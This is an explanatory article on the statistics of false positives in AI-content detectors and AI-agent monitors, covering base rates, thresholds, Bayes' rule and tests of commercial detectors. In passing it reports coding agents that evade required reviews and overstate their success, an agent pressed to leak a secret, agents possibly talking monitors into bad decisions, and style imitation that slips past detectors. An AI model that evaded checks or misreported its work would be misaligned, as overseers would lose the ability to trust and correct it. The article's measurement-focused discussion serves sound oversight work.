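# False positives from AI-content detectors and AI-agent monitors at population scale

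## Detectors, monitors and the errors they make

An AI-content detector is a program that classifies text, images, audio or video as made by an AI system or by a person. An AI-agent monitor checks for misbehaviour by an AI agent, which is a model that acts on a computer by running commands, editing files or sending data. Both tools can produce false positives, where they flag human work or acceptable actions, and false negatives, where they miss AI-generated content or misbehaviour. Universities, publishers, online platforms and AI companies now check thousands or millions of items, so even a very low false positive rate can produce many wrong flags.

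In November 2024 a first-year student at Adelphi University in New York handed in an essay for a world civilisation course. His professor ran it through Turnitin, a service that checks student work, which gave it an AI score of 100%. The essay received a zero and the university recorded an academic integrity violation. The student denied that AI had written it. His parents ran the essay through two other detectors, and both gave a 0% chance of AI writing. Two weeks after reporting him, the professor wrote to suggest that he contest the finding, but the university refused his appeal. Marber (2026), the judge in *Matter of Newby v Adelphi Univ*, annulled the finding as "without valid basis and devoid of reason" and ordered the university to clear the student's record. The judge based the ruling on the professor's second thoughts and the university's procedure, and did not decide who wrote the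 essay. The flag was probably wrong, but the evidence is thin because the student's parents chose the two detectors that cleared him.

The research group Epoch AI gave three commercial text detectors 495 passages that well-known writers had published before 2022, when ChatGPT did not yet exist, so any flag would be false. Pangram and GPTZero flagged none of the passages. Originality.ai flagged 19, of which 16 were fiction. A teacher or editor who received one of those 19 results could not have told it from a correct one.

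### What the tools take in and put out

A text detector usually takes only the finished text as input. Most commercial detectors, including Pangram and Originality.ai, are neural networks trained to separate human from AI writing using a large collection of labeled examples. According to Epoch AI, GPTZero relies on perplexity, a measure of how improbable a text's words are according to a language model, and on how much perplexity varies between passages. AI prose tends to be more predictable, but some human prose is predictable too. *Who Wrote This?* (Schnell, 2026) gives the example of people writing in a second language, who may use a narrower vocabulary and familiar constructions.

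A text detector returns a verdict such as "AI", "human" or, in some products, "mixed", often with a percentage that is easy to misread. Schnell points out that "98% AI-generated" might be a probability, the share of sentences that look machine-made, a rank within a reference collection, or a raw model score rescaled to look like a probability. Pangram's percentage is meant to show how much of the text is suspect, and its confidence is shown separately, but deBoer complains in *I Wouldn't Say Pangram is Broken* that many readers take "100% AI" to mean 100% confidence.

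Detectors for images, audio and video can apply the same method to pixels or sound. The music-streaming service Deezer has run an audio detector on its uploads since January 2025. According to The Decoder's *The flood of AI music*, it is designed to detect music from popular generators such as Suno and Udio.

Watermark readers do something different. They ignore style and look for a signal that the maker of the AI system put into the file on purpose. Google's *SynthID Detector* accepts an image, an audio track, a video or a text, scans it for Google's invisible watermark, and highlights the parts most likely to carry it. The tool in OpenAI's *Advancing content provenance for a safer, more transparent AI ecosystem* (2026) looks for the same type of watermark and also for Content Credentials, which are signed metadata recording where a file came from. A positive result from such a reader can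 be strong evidence. A negative one says little, because a screenshot can strip the metadata and because many generators add no mark that the reader would recognise. OpenAI's tool accordingly draws no conclusion when it finds nothing. (A later section covers how researchers test watermarks.)

An agent monitor reads a record of behaviour. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes one that checks the actions of the company's coding agent before they run. It sees the user's messages and the agent's tool calls, such as shell commands and web requests, and decides whether to block each action. The designers withhold the agent's own commentary so that the agent cannot talk the monitor into a bad decision. Other monitors do read an agent's written reasoning. OpenAI's monitor for its Codex agent judges only requests to act outside the sandbox, a confined area of the computer where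 the agent may work freely. Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues (2026), in *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight*, illustrate the proportions with 10,000 actions: 9,280 stayed inside the sandbox and 720 went to the monitor, which denied 7.

Misbehaviour by an agent is harder to define than AI authorship of an essay. How an essay was written is a matter of fact, even if nobody can establish it. Whether an agent misbehaved by deleting files depends on what the user asked for, so the same command can be acceptable in one session but not in another. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the monitor correctly identified the command as dangerous but misclassified it as approved by the user.

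### Who runs them

Schools and universities were early users of AI detectors. NPR's *Teachers are using software to see if students used AI* (2025) describes a typical dispute, in which a Maryland teacher lowered a student's grade on an assignment the student says she wrote herself. Editors also screen submissions, and Johnston (2026), in *Your writing was flagged as AI. What does that actually mean?*, reports on writers who say the tools wrongly flagged their work as AI-generated.

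Platforms check much larger volumes. The Decoder reports that Deezer counts nearly 75,000 fully AI-generated tracks a day, about 44% of all uploads. These figures imply about 170,000 tracks to check daily. Wendel (2026), in *AI music toggle lets users filter content*, reports that by October 2026 Deezer had detected more than 42 million AI tracks and excluded them from its recommendations.

AI companies check their own agents. Anthropic made its monitor the default for new Claude Code sessions on most individual and team plans from 14 August 2026 (*Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*, 2026), and in October announced the same for most of its Claude apps. The monitor takes over from users, who used to approve risky actions one at a time.

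### From score to flag

A detector's verdict is normally based on a score. *Artificial Writing and Automated Detection* (Jabarian and Imas, 2025) sets out the standard form, in which the detector assigns each text a number *s* between 0 and 1, higher for texts more likely to be AI-generated, and flags the text if *s* is at or above a threshold *τ*. A person at the company that sells the tool or at the institution that uses it chooses the threshold.

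One common way to choose a detector's threshold is to fix the false positive rate first. *Large Language Model Turnover Undermines Screening for Artificial Intelligence-Assisted Scientific Writing* (2026) scores 5,000 human-written abstracts and places the threshold at the 99th percentile. About 50 of the abstracts score at or above it, which sets the false positive rate on those abstracts at 1%. Measuring how many AI texts the detector catches at that threshold requires a separate test on AI texts.

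When a product returns labels instead of a score, the user still sets a threshold by choosing which labels count as a flag. *AI-written admissions essays are widespread but penalized* (2026) tests detectors on application essays that predate ChatGPT. GPTZero's false positive rate was very low when only its "AI" label counted, and about ten times as high when "mixed" and lower-confidence results also counted.

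An agent monitor that answers yes or no has no visible score, but the wording of its instructions similarly affects how readily it blocks actions. Anthropic told the first stage of its monitor to err on the side of blocking. That stage blocked 8.5% of harmless actions and missed 6.6% of a set of real dangerous ones. A second stage, which reviewed the blocked actions more carefully, cut wrong blocks to 0.4% but raised misses to 17%. The miss rates are rough because the set held only 52 dangerous actions, but misses would be expected to rise as wrong blocks fell.

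### Four outcomes

Take an invented example. A university checks 1,000 essays, of which AI wrote 100 and students wrote 900. The detector flags 108.

| | AI-written | Human-written | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Flagged** | 90 (true positives) | 18 (false positives) | 108 |
| **Not flagged** | 10 (false negatives) | 882 (true negatives) | 892 |
| **Total** | 100 | 900 | 1,000 |

All the basic measures come from this table, and they differ mainly in what they divide by.

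- *Prevalence*, or the base rate, is the share of all checked items that are guilty: 100 of 1,000, or 10%.
- *Recall* is the share of guilty items that the tool flags: 90 of 100, or 90%. Medicine calls it sensitivity. The miss rate, or false negative rate, is the remaining 10%.
- The *false positive rate* is the share of innocent items that the tool flags: 18 of 900, or 2%. Specificity is the other 98%.
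- *Precision* is the share of flagged items that are guilty: 90 of 108, or 83%. Medicine calls it positive predictive value.

People often confuse the false positive rate with precision, and take a false positive rate of 2% to mean that 2% of flags are false. In the example, the 18 false flags make up 2% of the human essays but 17% of the flagged essays. A student who wants to know the risk of a false accusation before handing in an essay needs the false positive rate, while a professor judging an essay that has already been flagged needs the precision.

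### Why one error buys the other

Suppose the detector in the example scores essays from 0 to 100. Most human essays score low and most AI essays score high, but the two groups overlap in the middle. The first three columns below show how the scores are distributed, and the last two show the error rates if the university sets the threshold at the bottom of each band.

| Score | Human essays | AI essays | False positive rate | Recall |
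|---|---|---|---|---|
| 80–100 | 2 | 65 | 0.2% | 65% |
| 60–79 | 16 | 25 | 2% | 90% |
| 40–59 | 72 | 7 | 10% | 97% |
| 20–39 | 170 | 2 | 29% | 99% |
| 0–19 | 640 | 1 | 100% | 100% |

The outcome table above uses a threshold of 60. Lowering it to 40 catches 7 more AI essays but also flags 72 more human ones. Raising it to 80 spares 16 students a false flag but lets 25 AI essays through. No threshold avoids both errors, because some human essays score higher than some AI essays.

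The bands also show how strongly a single score suggests that an essay is AI-written. A score from 60 to 79 occurs for 25% of the AI essays and 1.8% of the human ones, so an AI essay is about 14 times as likely to score in that range. This likelihood ratio is only about 0.9 for scores from 40 to 59, so a score in that band gives the professor almost no evidence either way.

A better detector would pull the two piles further apart, but only up to a limit. Schnell works the limit out for an ideal detector that knows exactly how probable every possible text is from a human source and from an AI source. Such a detector always picks the likelier source, and it errs whenever the text in fact came from the less likely one. If the two sources are equally common, its average error is

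½ × (1 − TV),

where TV, the total variation distance, runs from 0 for identical distributions to 1 for distributions with no text in common. The term in brackets is the overlap. In the example, adding up the smaller of the two shares in each band gives an overlap of 12%, so no rule that uses only these bands can average below 6% error. The threshold of 60 achieves exactly that, with 2% on human essays and 10% on AI essays. Better information, such as a longer text, can shrink the overlap. A cleverer rule applied to the same information cannot.

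Plotting recall against the false positive rate for every possible threshold gives the *ROC curve* (for "receiver operating characteristic"). A useless detector traces the diagonal, where recall and false positive rate are equal, and a perfect one reaches the top left corner. Researchers often summarize the curve by the area under it, which equals the probability that a randomly chosen AI text outscores a randomly chosen human one. The detector in the example has an area of about 0.98, where 1 is perfect, but it misses 35 of the 100 AI essays if the university requires a false positive rate of 0.2%. For large populations, the far left of the curve matters most, and the area doesn't show how well a detector performs there. Papers such as *AEyeDE* (2026), which proposes a text detector, therefore also report recall at a fixed false positive rate of 1%.

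The choice of threshold matters more for some detectors than for others. Jabarian and Imas tested four detectors on 1,992 human passages and matching AI ones, moving the threshold from 0.1 to 0.9. Pangram's false positive rate fell from 0.1% to zero, while the share of Claude Opus 4 text it missed rose from 1.2% to 2.9%. GPTZero's false positive rate stayed at 0.71% throughout, so practically no human passage scored between 0.1 and 0.9. The human passages it wrongly flagged scored above that range, and a stricter threshold within it would not have removed those errors. RoBERTa, an older open-source detector, missed less than 5% of the AI passages at every setting but also flagged at least 90% of the human ones.

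### What "99% accurate" leaves out

Accuracy is the share of all items that the tool classifies correctly. In the outcome table it is 972 of 1,000, or 97.2%, although 17% of the flags are false. Accuracy combines false positives and misses into one figure, and it depends on the mix of items in the test.

If AI wrote 10 of 1,000 essays, a program that never flags anything is 99% accurate, because it gets the other 990 right. A detector that catches all 10 but wrongly flags 10 human-written essays is also 99% accurate, yet half of its flags are false. In a test with 500 essays of each kind, a detector that misses 5 AI essays and wrongly flags 5 human ones is again 99% accurate, but 99% of its flags are correct.

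A detector's accuracy depends on the mix of human and AI text, which nobody knows outside a test. Wheeler therefore argues in *Pangram is good* that buyers should ignore accuracy and ask for the false positive and false negative rates. Pangram advertises "99.8%+ accuracy" on text from the model GPT-5 and a false positive rate of 1 in 10,000. The false positive rate is more useful to a university because it does not change with the number of students who cheat. It can still change with the kind of writing those students produce, so a rate measured on one population may not hold for another. Even a rate that holds covers only human-written essays, so to work out how likely a flagged essay is to be AI-written, the university also needs the detector's recall (the share of AI-written essays it flags) and an estimate of how many essays are AI-written.

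## How many flags will be false

Bayes' rule gives the precision from the prevalence, the recall and the false positive rate. It is easiest to follow as a count of items.

### Counting flags on student papers

In *Heads we win, tails you lose*, Bassett, Bradshaw and colleagues (2026) consider a hypothetical detector with 90% recall and a 1% false positive rate that checks 1,000 student papers. If AI wrote 100 of the papers, the detector flags 90 of those and 9 of the 900 human papers. Of the 99 flags, 90 are correct, so the precision is 91%. They repeat the calculation for 10 and 300 AI papers, and the table below adds a case with 200.

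| AI papers per 1,000 | True flags | False flags | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 9 | 9.9 | 47.6% |
| 100 | 90 | 9 | 90.9% |
| 200 | 180 | 8 | 95.7% |
| 300 | 270 | 7 | 97.5% |

The number of false flags hardly changes from row to row because people wrote most of the papers in every row. Precision rises down the table because the bottom row has 30 times as many true flags as the top row.

With π for prevalence, *R* for recall and *F* for the false positive rate, the same sum is

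precision = π*R* / (π*R* + (1 − π)*F*).

The numerator is the share of all papers that are both AI-written and flagged. The denominator is the share of all papers that the detector flags, rightly or wrongly. With 100 AI papers, this gives 0.09 / (0.09 + 0.009), or 91% again.

Bayes' rule is often easier to use with odds:

odds after a flag = π / (1 − π) × *R* / *F*.

The last term is the likelihood ratio of a flag. For this detector it is 90, so a flag multiplies the odds of AI authorship by 90. With 10 AI papers in 1,000, the starting odds are 1 to 99, and a flag raises them to 90 to 99, just short of even. Precision passes 50% once prevalence exceeds *F* / (*R* + *F*), or about 1.1%.

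The share of flags that are false depends on the detector's false positive rate and on how much of the text AI wrote. Schnell gives the example of a detector with 95% recall and a 5% false positive rate, whose flag multiplies the odds that AI wrote an essay by 19. If AI wrote 1% of 10,000 essays, the detector produces 95 true flags and 495 false ones, so 16% of its flags are correct. If AI wrote half of them, it produces 4,750 true flags and 250 false ones, so 95% are correct.

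### Which row is the university in?

A university that receives a flag does not know which row of the table applies to it. Many universities decide misconduct cases on the balance of probabilities, meaning the charge must be more likely true than not. Bassett and colleagues argue that a detector result cannot meet this standard, because nobody knows how many students in a real cohort used AI. A working group at Mount Royal University in Canada took up the argument in its *Advisory* (2026), which recommends that instructors avoid AI detectors. The *Advisory* also reports that Washington State University dismissed a third of its AI cases because the only evidence came from a detector.

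The chance that a flag is false depends on the share of papers AI wrote, but a university doesn't need to know that share exactly. With the detector in the example, a flag is more likely right than wrong if AI wrote more than 1.1% of the papers, and the university can learn something about whether it did from its own flag rate (see below). A worse problem is that the false positive rate for its own students may differ from the tested 1%.

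The relevant prevalence is also that of the group the paper came from, which can differ a lot from the average. In *AI-written admissions essays are widespread but penalized*, GPTZero flagged at least one essay from 69% of international applicants in 2025 and from 39% of domestic ones. Similarly, a professor who checks only papers that already look suspicious will get higher precision than one who checks the whole class, if the suspicions are better than chance.

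### Counting flags on AI agents

Serious misbehaviour by AI agents may be far rarer than AI-written homework. Suppose a company checks 10 million trajectories, each the full record of one agent session, and 1 in 100,000 contains serious misbehaviour. Its monitor catches 80% of these and wrongly flags 0.1% of the rest, a tenth of the student detector's false positive rate.

Of the 10 million trajectories, 100 are bad, and the monitor flags 80 of them. It also flags 0.1% of the other 9,999,900, which is about 10,000. So 0.8% of the flags are correct, or roughly 1 in 126.

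Raising the recall would barely help. A monitor that caught all 100 bad trajectories would still have a precision of only 1%. For even odds, the false flags would have to fall from 10,000 to 80, which takes a false positive rate of about 0.0008%, or 8 in a million. That is 125 times lower than the rate the company started with. (Stefan Axelsson made the same point about alarms for computer intrusions, which a later section covers.)

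The share of flags that are false depends heavily on what the company counts as bad. In *Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild*, the research organisation Transluce looked for two fairly ordinary kinds of misconduct in 8,600 real coding sessions. A language model judged each session against a rubric, and a second model challenged every case the first rated severe. Transluce found severe evasion of checks, such as merging code without the required review, in 1.9% of the sessions from a public dataset. It found severe overstatement of success in 1.8% of sessions. If 1.9% of the 10 million trajectories were bad, the same hypothetical monitor would produce about 152,000 true flags and 9,800 false ones, so 94% of its flags would be correct.

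That 1.9% may not apply at another company. One user accounted for almost half of the severe evasion cases, possibly because that user's sessions contained explicit review rules that the agent could break. For a monitor looking for something rarer, such as deliberate sabotage, the odds would be much closer to those in the first example.

Test sets for monitors usually contain a far higher share of misbehaviour than real traffic does. The tests in *Towards a Unified Misuse Monitoring Benchmark* (Pramod, Oldfield and Bibi, 2026) include 582 harmful and 583 benign agent sessions. On an even mix, the monitor with 80% recall and a 0.1% false positive rate would have a precision of 99.9%. Pramod and colleagues therefore leave out the F1 score, which combines precision with recall, and report recall at a false positive rate below 10%. This is a sensible way to compare monitors, but a company that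 ran one at a 10% false positive rate would get about a million false flags from its 10 million trajectories.

### Per essay or per student

A false positive rate always refers to some unit, such as an essay or a single agent action. The people affected often care about a larger unit. A student may hand in 40 essays during a degree, and each one is another chance of a false flag. If the errors are independent, the chance of at least one false flag in *n* checks is

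1 − (1 − *F*)ⁿ.

If errors are independent, an honest student who submits 40 essays to a detector with a 1% false positive rate has a 33% chance of at least one false flag. A vendor can therefore truthfully advertise a 1% rate even though the detector will falsely flag about a third of such students before they graduate. An agent session of 100 harmless actions carries the same 33% risk at 0.4% per action, the rate at which Anthropic's two-stage monitor wrongly blocked harmless actions.

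The admissions data allow a check on real people, because each applicant submitted five essays, and those written before ChatGPT were almost certainly human. On its loosest setting, which counted "mixed" and low-confidence results as flags, GPTZero flagged 1.4% of the essays from 2020 but 6.4% of the applicants. A university that looked only at the essay rate would underestimate the share of applicants flagged by a factor of more than four.

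Whether to count flags by call or by session depends on what happens after a flag. *Pre-Crime for Agents, at the Last Second* (Raghav, 2026) makes this distinction for a monitor that scores every call to an agent's underlying model. If a flag sends only that call to a reviewer, the rate per call gives the reviewer's workload. If a flag stops the agent, the company needs to know how many sessions contain at least one flag.

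### Why false flags cluster

The 33% figures depend on the checks being independent, meaning that a false flag on one essay doesn't make a false flag on the next more likely. But one student's essays share a vocabulary, a level of formality and often a subject. If these features resemble AI writing in one essay, they do in the others too. The actions in an agent session similarly share a task and a set of tools.

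Clustering changes who receives false flags, but not the total number. If 10,000 honest students write 40 essays each and a detector wrongly flags 1% of the 400,000 essays, it produces 4,000 false flags, whether they are spread across many students or concentrated on a few.

- If the errors are independent, they hit about 3,300 students, most of them only once.
- If they all fall on 2% of students, whose style sets off the detector half the time, they hit 200 students about 20 times each.

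The clustering of false flags therefore spares most students but leaves the others much worse off, because repeated flags look like confirmation. If errors are independent, with 90% recall and a 1% false positive rate, each flag multiplies the odds of AI authorship by 0.9 / 0.01, or 90, and two flags multiply them by 8,100. For a student whose honest essays are flagged half the time, each flag multiplies the odds by only 0.9 / 0.5, or 1.8. A disciplinary panel that treats a second flag as strong new evidence will be wrong most often about these students.

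Real errors cluster much more in some cases than in others. In 2020, GPTZero flagged 6.4% of applicants, close to the 6.8% expected from independent errors at 1.4% per essay. Pangram's flags for 2022, again counting "mixed" results, clustered slightly more. It flagged 2.8% of essays and 11.9% of applicants, compared with the 13.2% of applicants expected if errors were independent.

Raghav found a larger gap. In that experiment, one AI agent pressed another for up to 20 rounds to reveal a secret, such as an access token, and a small classifier read the second agent's internal activations before each reply. Raghav set the threshold to flag 5% of harmless calls. Sessions in which the agent never leaked the secret had a median of 23 scored calls, so if errors were independent, about 69% of those sessions would have had at least one flag. In fact 59% did, which is still far too many for a monitor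 that halts the agent at every flag. A stricter threshold, chosen to halt only about 1 in 20 of the sessions without a leak, caught just 26% of the sessions in which the agent leaked the secret.

Running several detectors on the same essay raises the same problem. Schnell recounts a 2023 experiment in which Weixin Liang and colleagues gave seven detectors 91 human-written essays by non-native speakers of English. On average, the detectors wrongly flagged 61% of the essays. If their errors had been independent, about 3 essays at most would have been flagged by all seven, but 18 were. The detectors are out of date, but the experiment shows that a unanimous verdict can come from a shared weakness.

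Studies disagree about whether current detectors still make more errors on students who learned English later. HEPI's *AI detectors and the fairness gap*, from a British higher-education think tank, concludes that false positive rates vary with the tool, the sample and the settings, and are highest for these students. The admissions study found no higher rate for international applicants or for those who had taken an English test. Both findings can be right, because applicants to a competitive master's programme probably write better English than most language learners.

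### Estimating prevalence from the flag rate

An institution can estimate the prevalence from the share of items its tool flags, if it knows the tool's error rates. Some flags come from guilty items and the rest from innocent ones, so the flag rate *q* is

*q* = π*R* + (1 − π)*F*.

Solving for the prevalence gives

π = (*q* − *F*) / (*R* − *F*).

Epidemiologists call this the Rogan–Gladen correction, after a 1978 paper, and use it to estimate how common a disease is from an imperfect test. Suppose the detector with 90% recall and a 1% false positive rate flags 990 of 10,000 papers, or 9.9%. The estimated share of papers with AI content is (9.9 − 1) / (90 − 1), or 10%.

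Sometimes the correction barely changes the estimate. *Agent Skills in the Wild* (2026) applies it to a scan for security flaws in "skills", which are add-on packages for AI agents. The scanner flagged 26.1% of them. On a hand-checked sample of 200, it had 82.5% recall and a 5.8% false positive rate, which gives a corrected prevalence of 26.5%. The estimate barely moved because the scanner missed about as many flawed skills as it flagged sound ones. By these figures, about 16% of the flags were still false.

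### When the estimate breaks down

The correction subtracts the false positive rate from the flag rate, so it works poorly when the two are close. Suppose a university tests its detector on 1,000 human essays and finds 10 false flags. Its best estimate of the false positive rate is 1%, but with so few errors the true rate could plausibly be from 0.5% to 1.8%. If the detector then flags 1.2% of this year's papers, that rate is within the plausible range for false positives, so the flags could all be false.

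| Assumed false positive rate | Estimated prevalence |
|---|---|
| 0.5% | 0.8% |
| 1.0% | 0.2% |
| 1.8% | −0.7% |

The formula gives a negative prevalence, which is impossible, whenever the flag rate is below the assumed false positive rate, as *A Priori Determination of the Pretest Probability* (2024) points out. The university can't tell from these figures whether AI wrote 80 papers in 10,000 or none. Most of the uncertainty comes from the test on human essays, so checking more of this year's papers would not solve the problem. *Estimating SARS-CoV-2 Seroprevalence* (2021) divides the uncertainty among the three samples used to measure recall, the false positive rate and the flag rate, and notes that enlarging one of the first two can help more than enlarging the third.

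False positive rates are often measured on small test sets. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026) uses the correction on a model that sorted 65,704 pairs of peer-review comments into similar and not similar. The researchers measured the model's false positive rate on 94 pairs. It got 3 wrong, a rate of 3.2%, with a plausible range of about 1% to 9%. They carried this uncertainty into their results by resampling the error rates 10,000 times, which is good practice. But if the model had called only 5% of pairs similar, that range would have meant the true share could be anything from zero to almost 5%.

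The method does not work for the hypothetical company with 10 million trajectories. Its monitor flags 0.1008% of them, and the 100 bad trajectories account for only 0.0008 percentage points of that. To measure the false positive rate that precisely, the company would need about 60 million trajectories that it knew to be benign. Even if it knew the rate exactly, the number of false flags would typically vary by about 100 from one batch to the next by chance, which is more than the 80 true flags it is trying to find. To learn the prevalence, the company would have to investigate the flagged sessions and establish which were bad.

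The formula also fails if the tool catches almost nothing. *Catching One in Five* (Zhang, Wang and Lei, 2026) describes an agent that takes food and drink orders and the automatic check meant to stop faulty versions of it. The check flagged none of 100 test conversations, in which human reviewers confirmed 23 distinct defects. A language model had noted many such problems, but the developers had never connected its quality scores to the check. With recall and false positive rate both at zero, the formula divides zero by zero and gives no estimate.

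A false positive rate measured on the wrong population can cause larger errors than one measured on a small sample. In *The uneven rise of AI-generated web content*, Visokay, Pan and colleagues (2026) ran an open version of Pangram's detector on 5.1 million web pages, with thresholds set to give a 1% false positive rate on benchmark text. Among pages collected before 2022, when almost no web text came from AI, the detector flagged 4.5% of the English-only pages and 28.5% of the bilingual ones. An analyst who adjusted the 28.5% using the benchmark's 1% false positive rate and the detector's recall of about 73% for English AI text would have concluded that AI wrote 38% of those bilingual pages.

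Visokay and colleagues avoided this by measuring false positives on the old pages themselves, separately for different languages, page lengths and kinds of site. They also ran a newer commercial version of Pangram on 20,100 of the old pages. It flagged 2, neither of which was among the 1,593 that the open version had flagged, so the open version's flags were almost certainly errors. After correction, they estimate that 24% of pages contained AI-generated or AI-edited text in August 2026, with a range of 22.9% to 24.4%. The range is narrow because AI text is now common and they had millions of old pages to measure errors on.

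### When most flags are right

The examples with very low precision all assume that what is being detected is rare, but AI writing often isn't. In the admissions data, GPTZero's strictest setting flagged at least one essay from 56% of applicants in 2025, compared with about 1% in the years before ChatGPT. It flagged 29.4% of all essays in 2025 and at most 0.3% in the earlier years.

These figures put an upper limit on the share of flags that are false, without any estimate of recall or prevalence. False flags make up at most *F* of all items, the share they would reach if every item were innocent. Since *q* of all items are flagged, at most *F* / *q* of the flags are false. For the 2025 essays this is 0.3 / 29.4, so at most about 1% of the flags were false if the false positive rate had not changed.

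A university can calculate the largest share of its flags that could be false by dividing its detector's false positive rate by the share of papers it flags. If a detector with a 1% false positive rate flags 10% of papers, at most a tenth of the flags are false. If it flags 1.9%, up to about half of them could be. The calculation needs a large group, because one or two flags in a class of 30 are too few to estimate the flag rate reliably.

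Bassett and colleagues also object that students now read so much AI text that their own writing may resemble it. If so, the false positive rate on old essays would understate the rate on current ones. This is plausible, and we can't rule it out by testing old essays. But for half of the 2025 flags to be false, the detector would have to flag at least 14.7% of human essays, about 50 times the highest rate measured before ChatGPT. It seems very unlikely that human style changed that much within three years, so most of the flags were probably right.

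Even where AI text is common, most of a detector's flags can be false if its false positive rate is high. If AI text were as common on bilingual web pages as on the web as a whole (24%), more than half of the flags from the web study's open detector on those pages would be false, because it flags 28.5% of the human-written ones. Even a very precise detector wrongly flags some people. With 1,000 applicants and 5,000 essays, the 2025 rates imply about 1,470 flagged essays, of which up to 15 would be the applicants' own work.

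## Measuring a very low false positive rate: AI-text detectors

All of these calculations need a false positive rate measured on text known to be human-written. The best text detectors now produce so few false positives that a test on a few hundred passages often finds none. The true rate is still unlikely to be zero, and the smaller the test, the higher it could be.

### The rule of three

If a detector wrongly flags a share *F* of human texts, the chance that it flags none of *n* independent texts is (1 − *F*)ⁿ. With a rate of 1% and 100 texts, that chance is 37%, so a clean result on 100 texts is weak evidence that the rate is below 1%. By convention, statisticians rule out only rates that would give a clean result less than 5% of the time. Solving (1 − *F*)ⁿ = 0.05 gives the highest rate they can't rule out, *F* ≈ 3/*n*, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3.

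Under the rule of three, if a test finds no errors in *n* items, the 95% upper bound on the error rate is about 3/*n*. *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* (Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues, 1995) recommended the rule to surgeons reading reports of operations without complications, provided there were more than 30 patients.

*Synthetic Sources?* (2026), a study of AI-written pages among the sources that AI search engines cite, reports a "zero false positive rate" for Pangram and GPTZero, based on tests of each on 200 human-written texts. By the rule of three, either detector's true rate could still be as high as 1.5%, which is 150 times the 1 in 10,000 that Pangram advertises.

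To show that a detector's false positive rate is below 1 in 10,000, a tester must run it on about 30,000 human-written texts with no false flags. Each false flag raises the number of texts required.

| False flags found | 95% upper bound | Texts needed to show 1 in 10,000 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3.0/*n* | 30,000 |
| 1 | 4.7/*n* | 47,000 |
| 2 | 6.3/*n* | 63,000 |
| 3 | 7.8/*n* | 78,000 |

A detector whose true rate is exactly 1 in 10,000 would almost always fail the smallest of these tests, because it would make three errors on average in 30,000 texts. A detector would need a true rate of about 1 in 100,000 to have a 74% chance of passing.

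### Epoch AI's test

Epoch AI's 495 human passages, each about 500 words long, came from 99 authors, five from each, and were split equally between blogs, fiction and scientific writing. Epoch also generated passages with three AI models (Claude Opus 4.8, GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro) in two ways. In one, the model was given five of an author's real passages and wrote a new piece in the same style. In the other, it was given only a short prompt on the same topic, such as "Write a short story about a lost dog".

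| | Pangram | GPTZero | Originality.ai |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human passages flagged (of 495) | 0 | 0 | 19 (4%) |
| AI passages missed, short prompt (of 297) | 0 | 2 (1%) | 1 (0.3%) |
| AI passages missed, imitating an author (of 297) | 30 (10%) | 32 (11%) | 53 (18%) |

Pangram and GPTZero caught nearly all the AI text that came from a short prompt, so they did not avoid false positives simply by flagging very little. Imitating an author's style evaded detection most often in scientific writing, where each detector missed about a quarter of the passages or slightly more. Pangram missed 16 of the 33 scientific imitations that Gemini wrote. Some of the misses were "mixed" verdicts, which Epoch counted as errors because a model had written the whole passage. Counting them as detections would lower the miss rate on imitations to 6% for Pangram and 9% for GPTZero.

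Pangram and GPTZero made no errors in 495 passages, so the rule of three gives an upper bound of about 0.6% on their false positive rates. A university that checks 10,000 human-written essays could therefore expect between zero and about 60 false flags.

The true bound is weaker, because the rule assumes independent errors and false flags tend to cluster by author. Statisticians adjust for this by replacing *n* with an effective number of passages,

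*n* / (1 + (*m* − 1)ρ),

where *m* is the number of passages per author and ρ is the correlation between errors on the same author's work. If ρ is 0, all 495 passages count and the bound stays at 0.6%. If ρ is 0.5, they are worth only 165 passages and the bound rises to 1.8%. If a detector always flags either all five of an author's passages or none, there are in effect only 99 observations and the bound is 3%. A test without errors gives no way to estimate ρ, so one passage from each of 495 authors would have been much more informative.

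Tests on web pages have the same problem. Visokay and colleagues found that false positives cluster by website, probably because the detector reacts to a site's template. A thousand pages from ten sites would therefore be a poor test, even if it produced no false positives.

The measured rate also depends on the mix of writing in the test. Originality.ai flagged 10% of the fiction and 1% of the other passages. Its overall rate was 4% because fiction made up a third of the test. Epoch's passages were also by well-known writers, and a detector may score a first-year student's essay quite differently.

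### Results by length and genre

Jabarian and Imas used a larger and more varied set of human text, with 1,992 passages from six genres, all written before 2020. Four AI models wrote a matching passage for each. The table shows each detector's false positive rate by genre, at the threshold that maximized its recall minus its false positive rate in that genre.

| Genre | Human passages | Average words | Pangram | GPTZero | Originality.ai |
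|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon reviews | 200 | 80 | 0.5% | 2.4% | 1.7% |
| Restaurant reviews | 100 | 133 | 0.8% | 1.0% | 2.2% |
| Blogs | 200 | 199 | 0% | 0.5% | 0% |
| News | 300 | 460 | 0.1% | 1.0% | 0.3% |
| Résumés | 192 | 790 | 0% | 0% | 0.1% |
| Novels | 1,000 | 967 | 0% | 0.5% | 0.3% |

Reviews produced most of the highest rates, probably because they are short and give a detector less text to judge. But the genres differ in length, so the table cannot separate the effect of length from that of genre. Jabarian and Imas also chose the thresholds on the same passages they used to measure the errors, which makes each detector look somewhat better than it would on new text.

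A buyer normally applies one threshold to everything. At a threshold of 0.5, Pangram flagged none of the 1,992 passages, Originality.ai flagged 0.1% and GPTZero flagged 0.7%. The rule of three gives an upper bound of 0.15% on Pangram's rate for this mix of text, but half of the mix is novels. For restaurant reviews alone, zero flags in 100 passages gives a looser upper bound of 3%.

On passages under 50 words, Pangram wrongly flagged up to 2.5% and GPTZero up to 3.3%, depending on the genre. Neither flagged any of the very short news items, but that result means little because the sample was probably tiny. The miss rates Jabarian and Imas give for the matching AI items are all multiples of one ninth, which implies only nine items. Even a detector with a true false positive rate of 28% would flag none of nine items about one time in 20.

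Jabarian and Imas then set a limit of 0.5% on false positives and asked how much AI text each detector could still catch. (A later section explains this method of choosing a threshold.) Only Pangram met the limit without missing much more AI text. Originality.ai could stay below 0.5%, but at a threshold of 0.5 it missed 16% of the text by GPT-4.1 and 37% of the text by Claude Opus 4. GPTZero's false positive rate stayed at 0.7% at every threshold up to 0.9, so it could meet the limit only with a threshold above 0.9.

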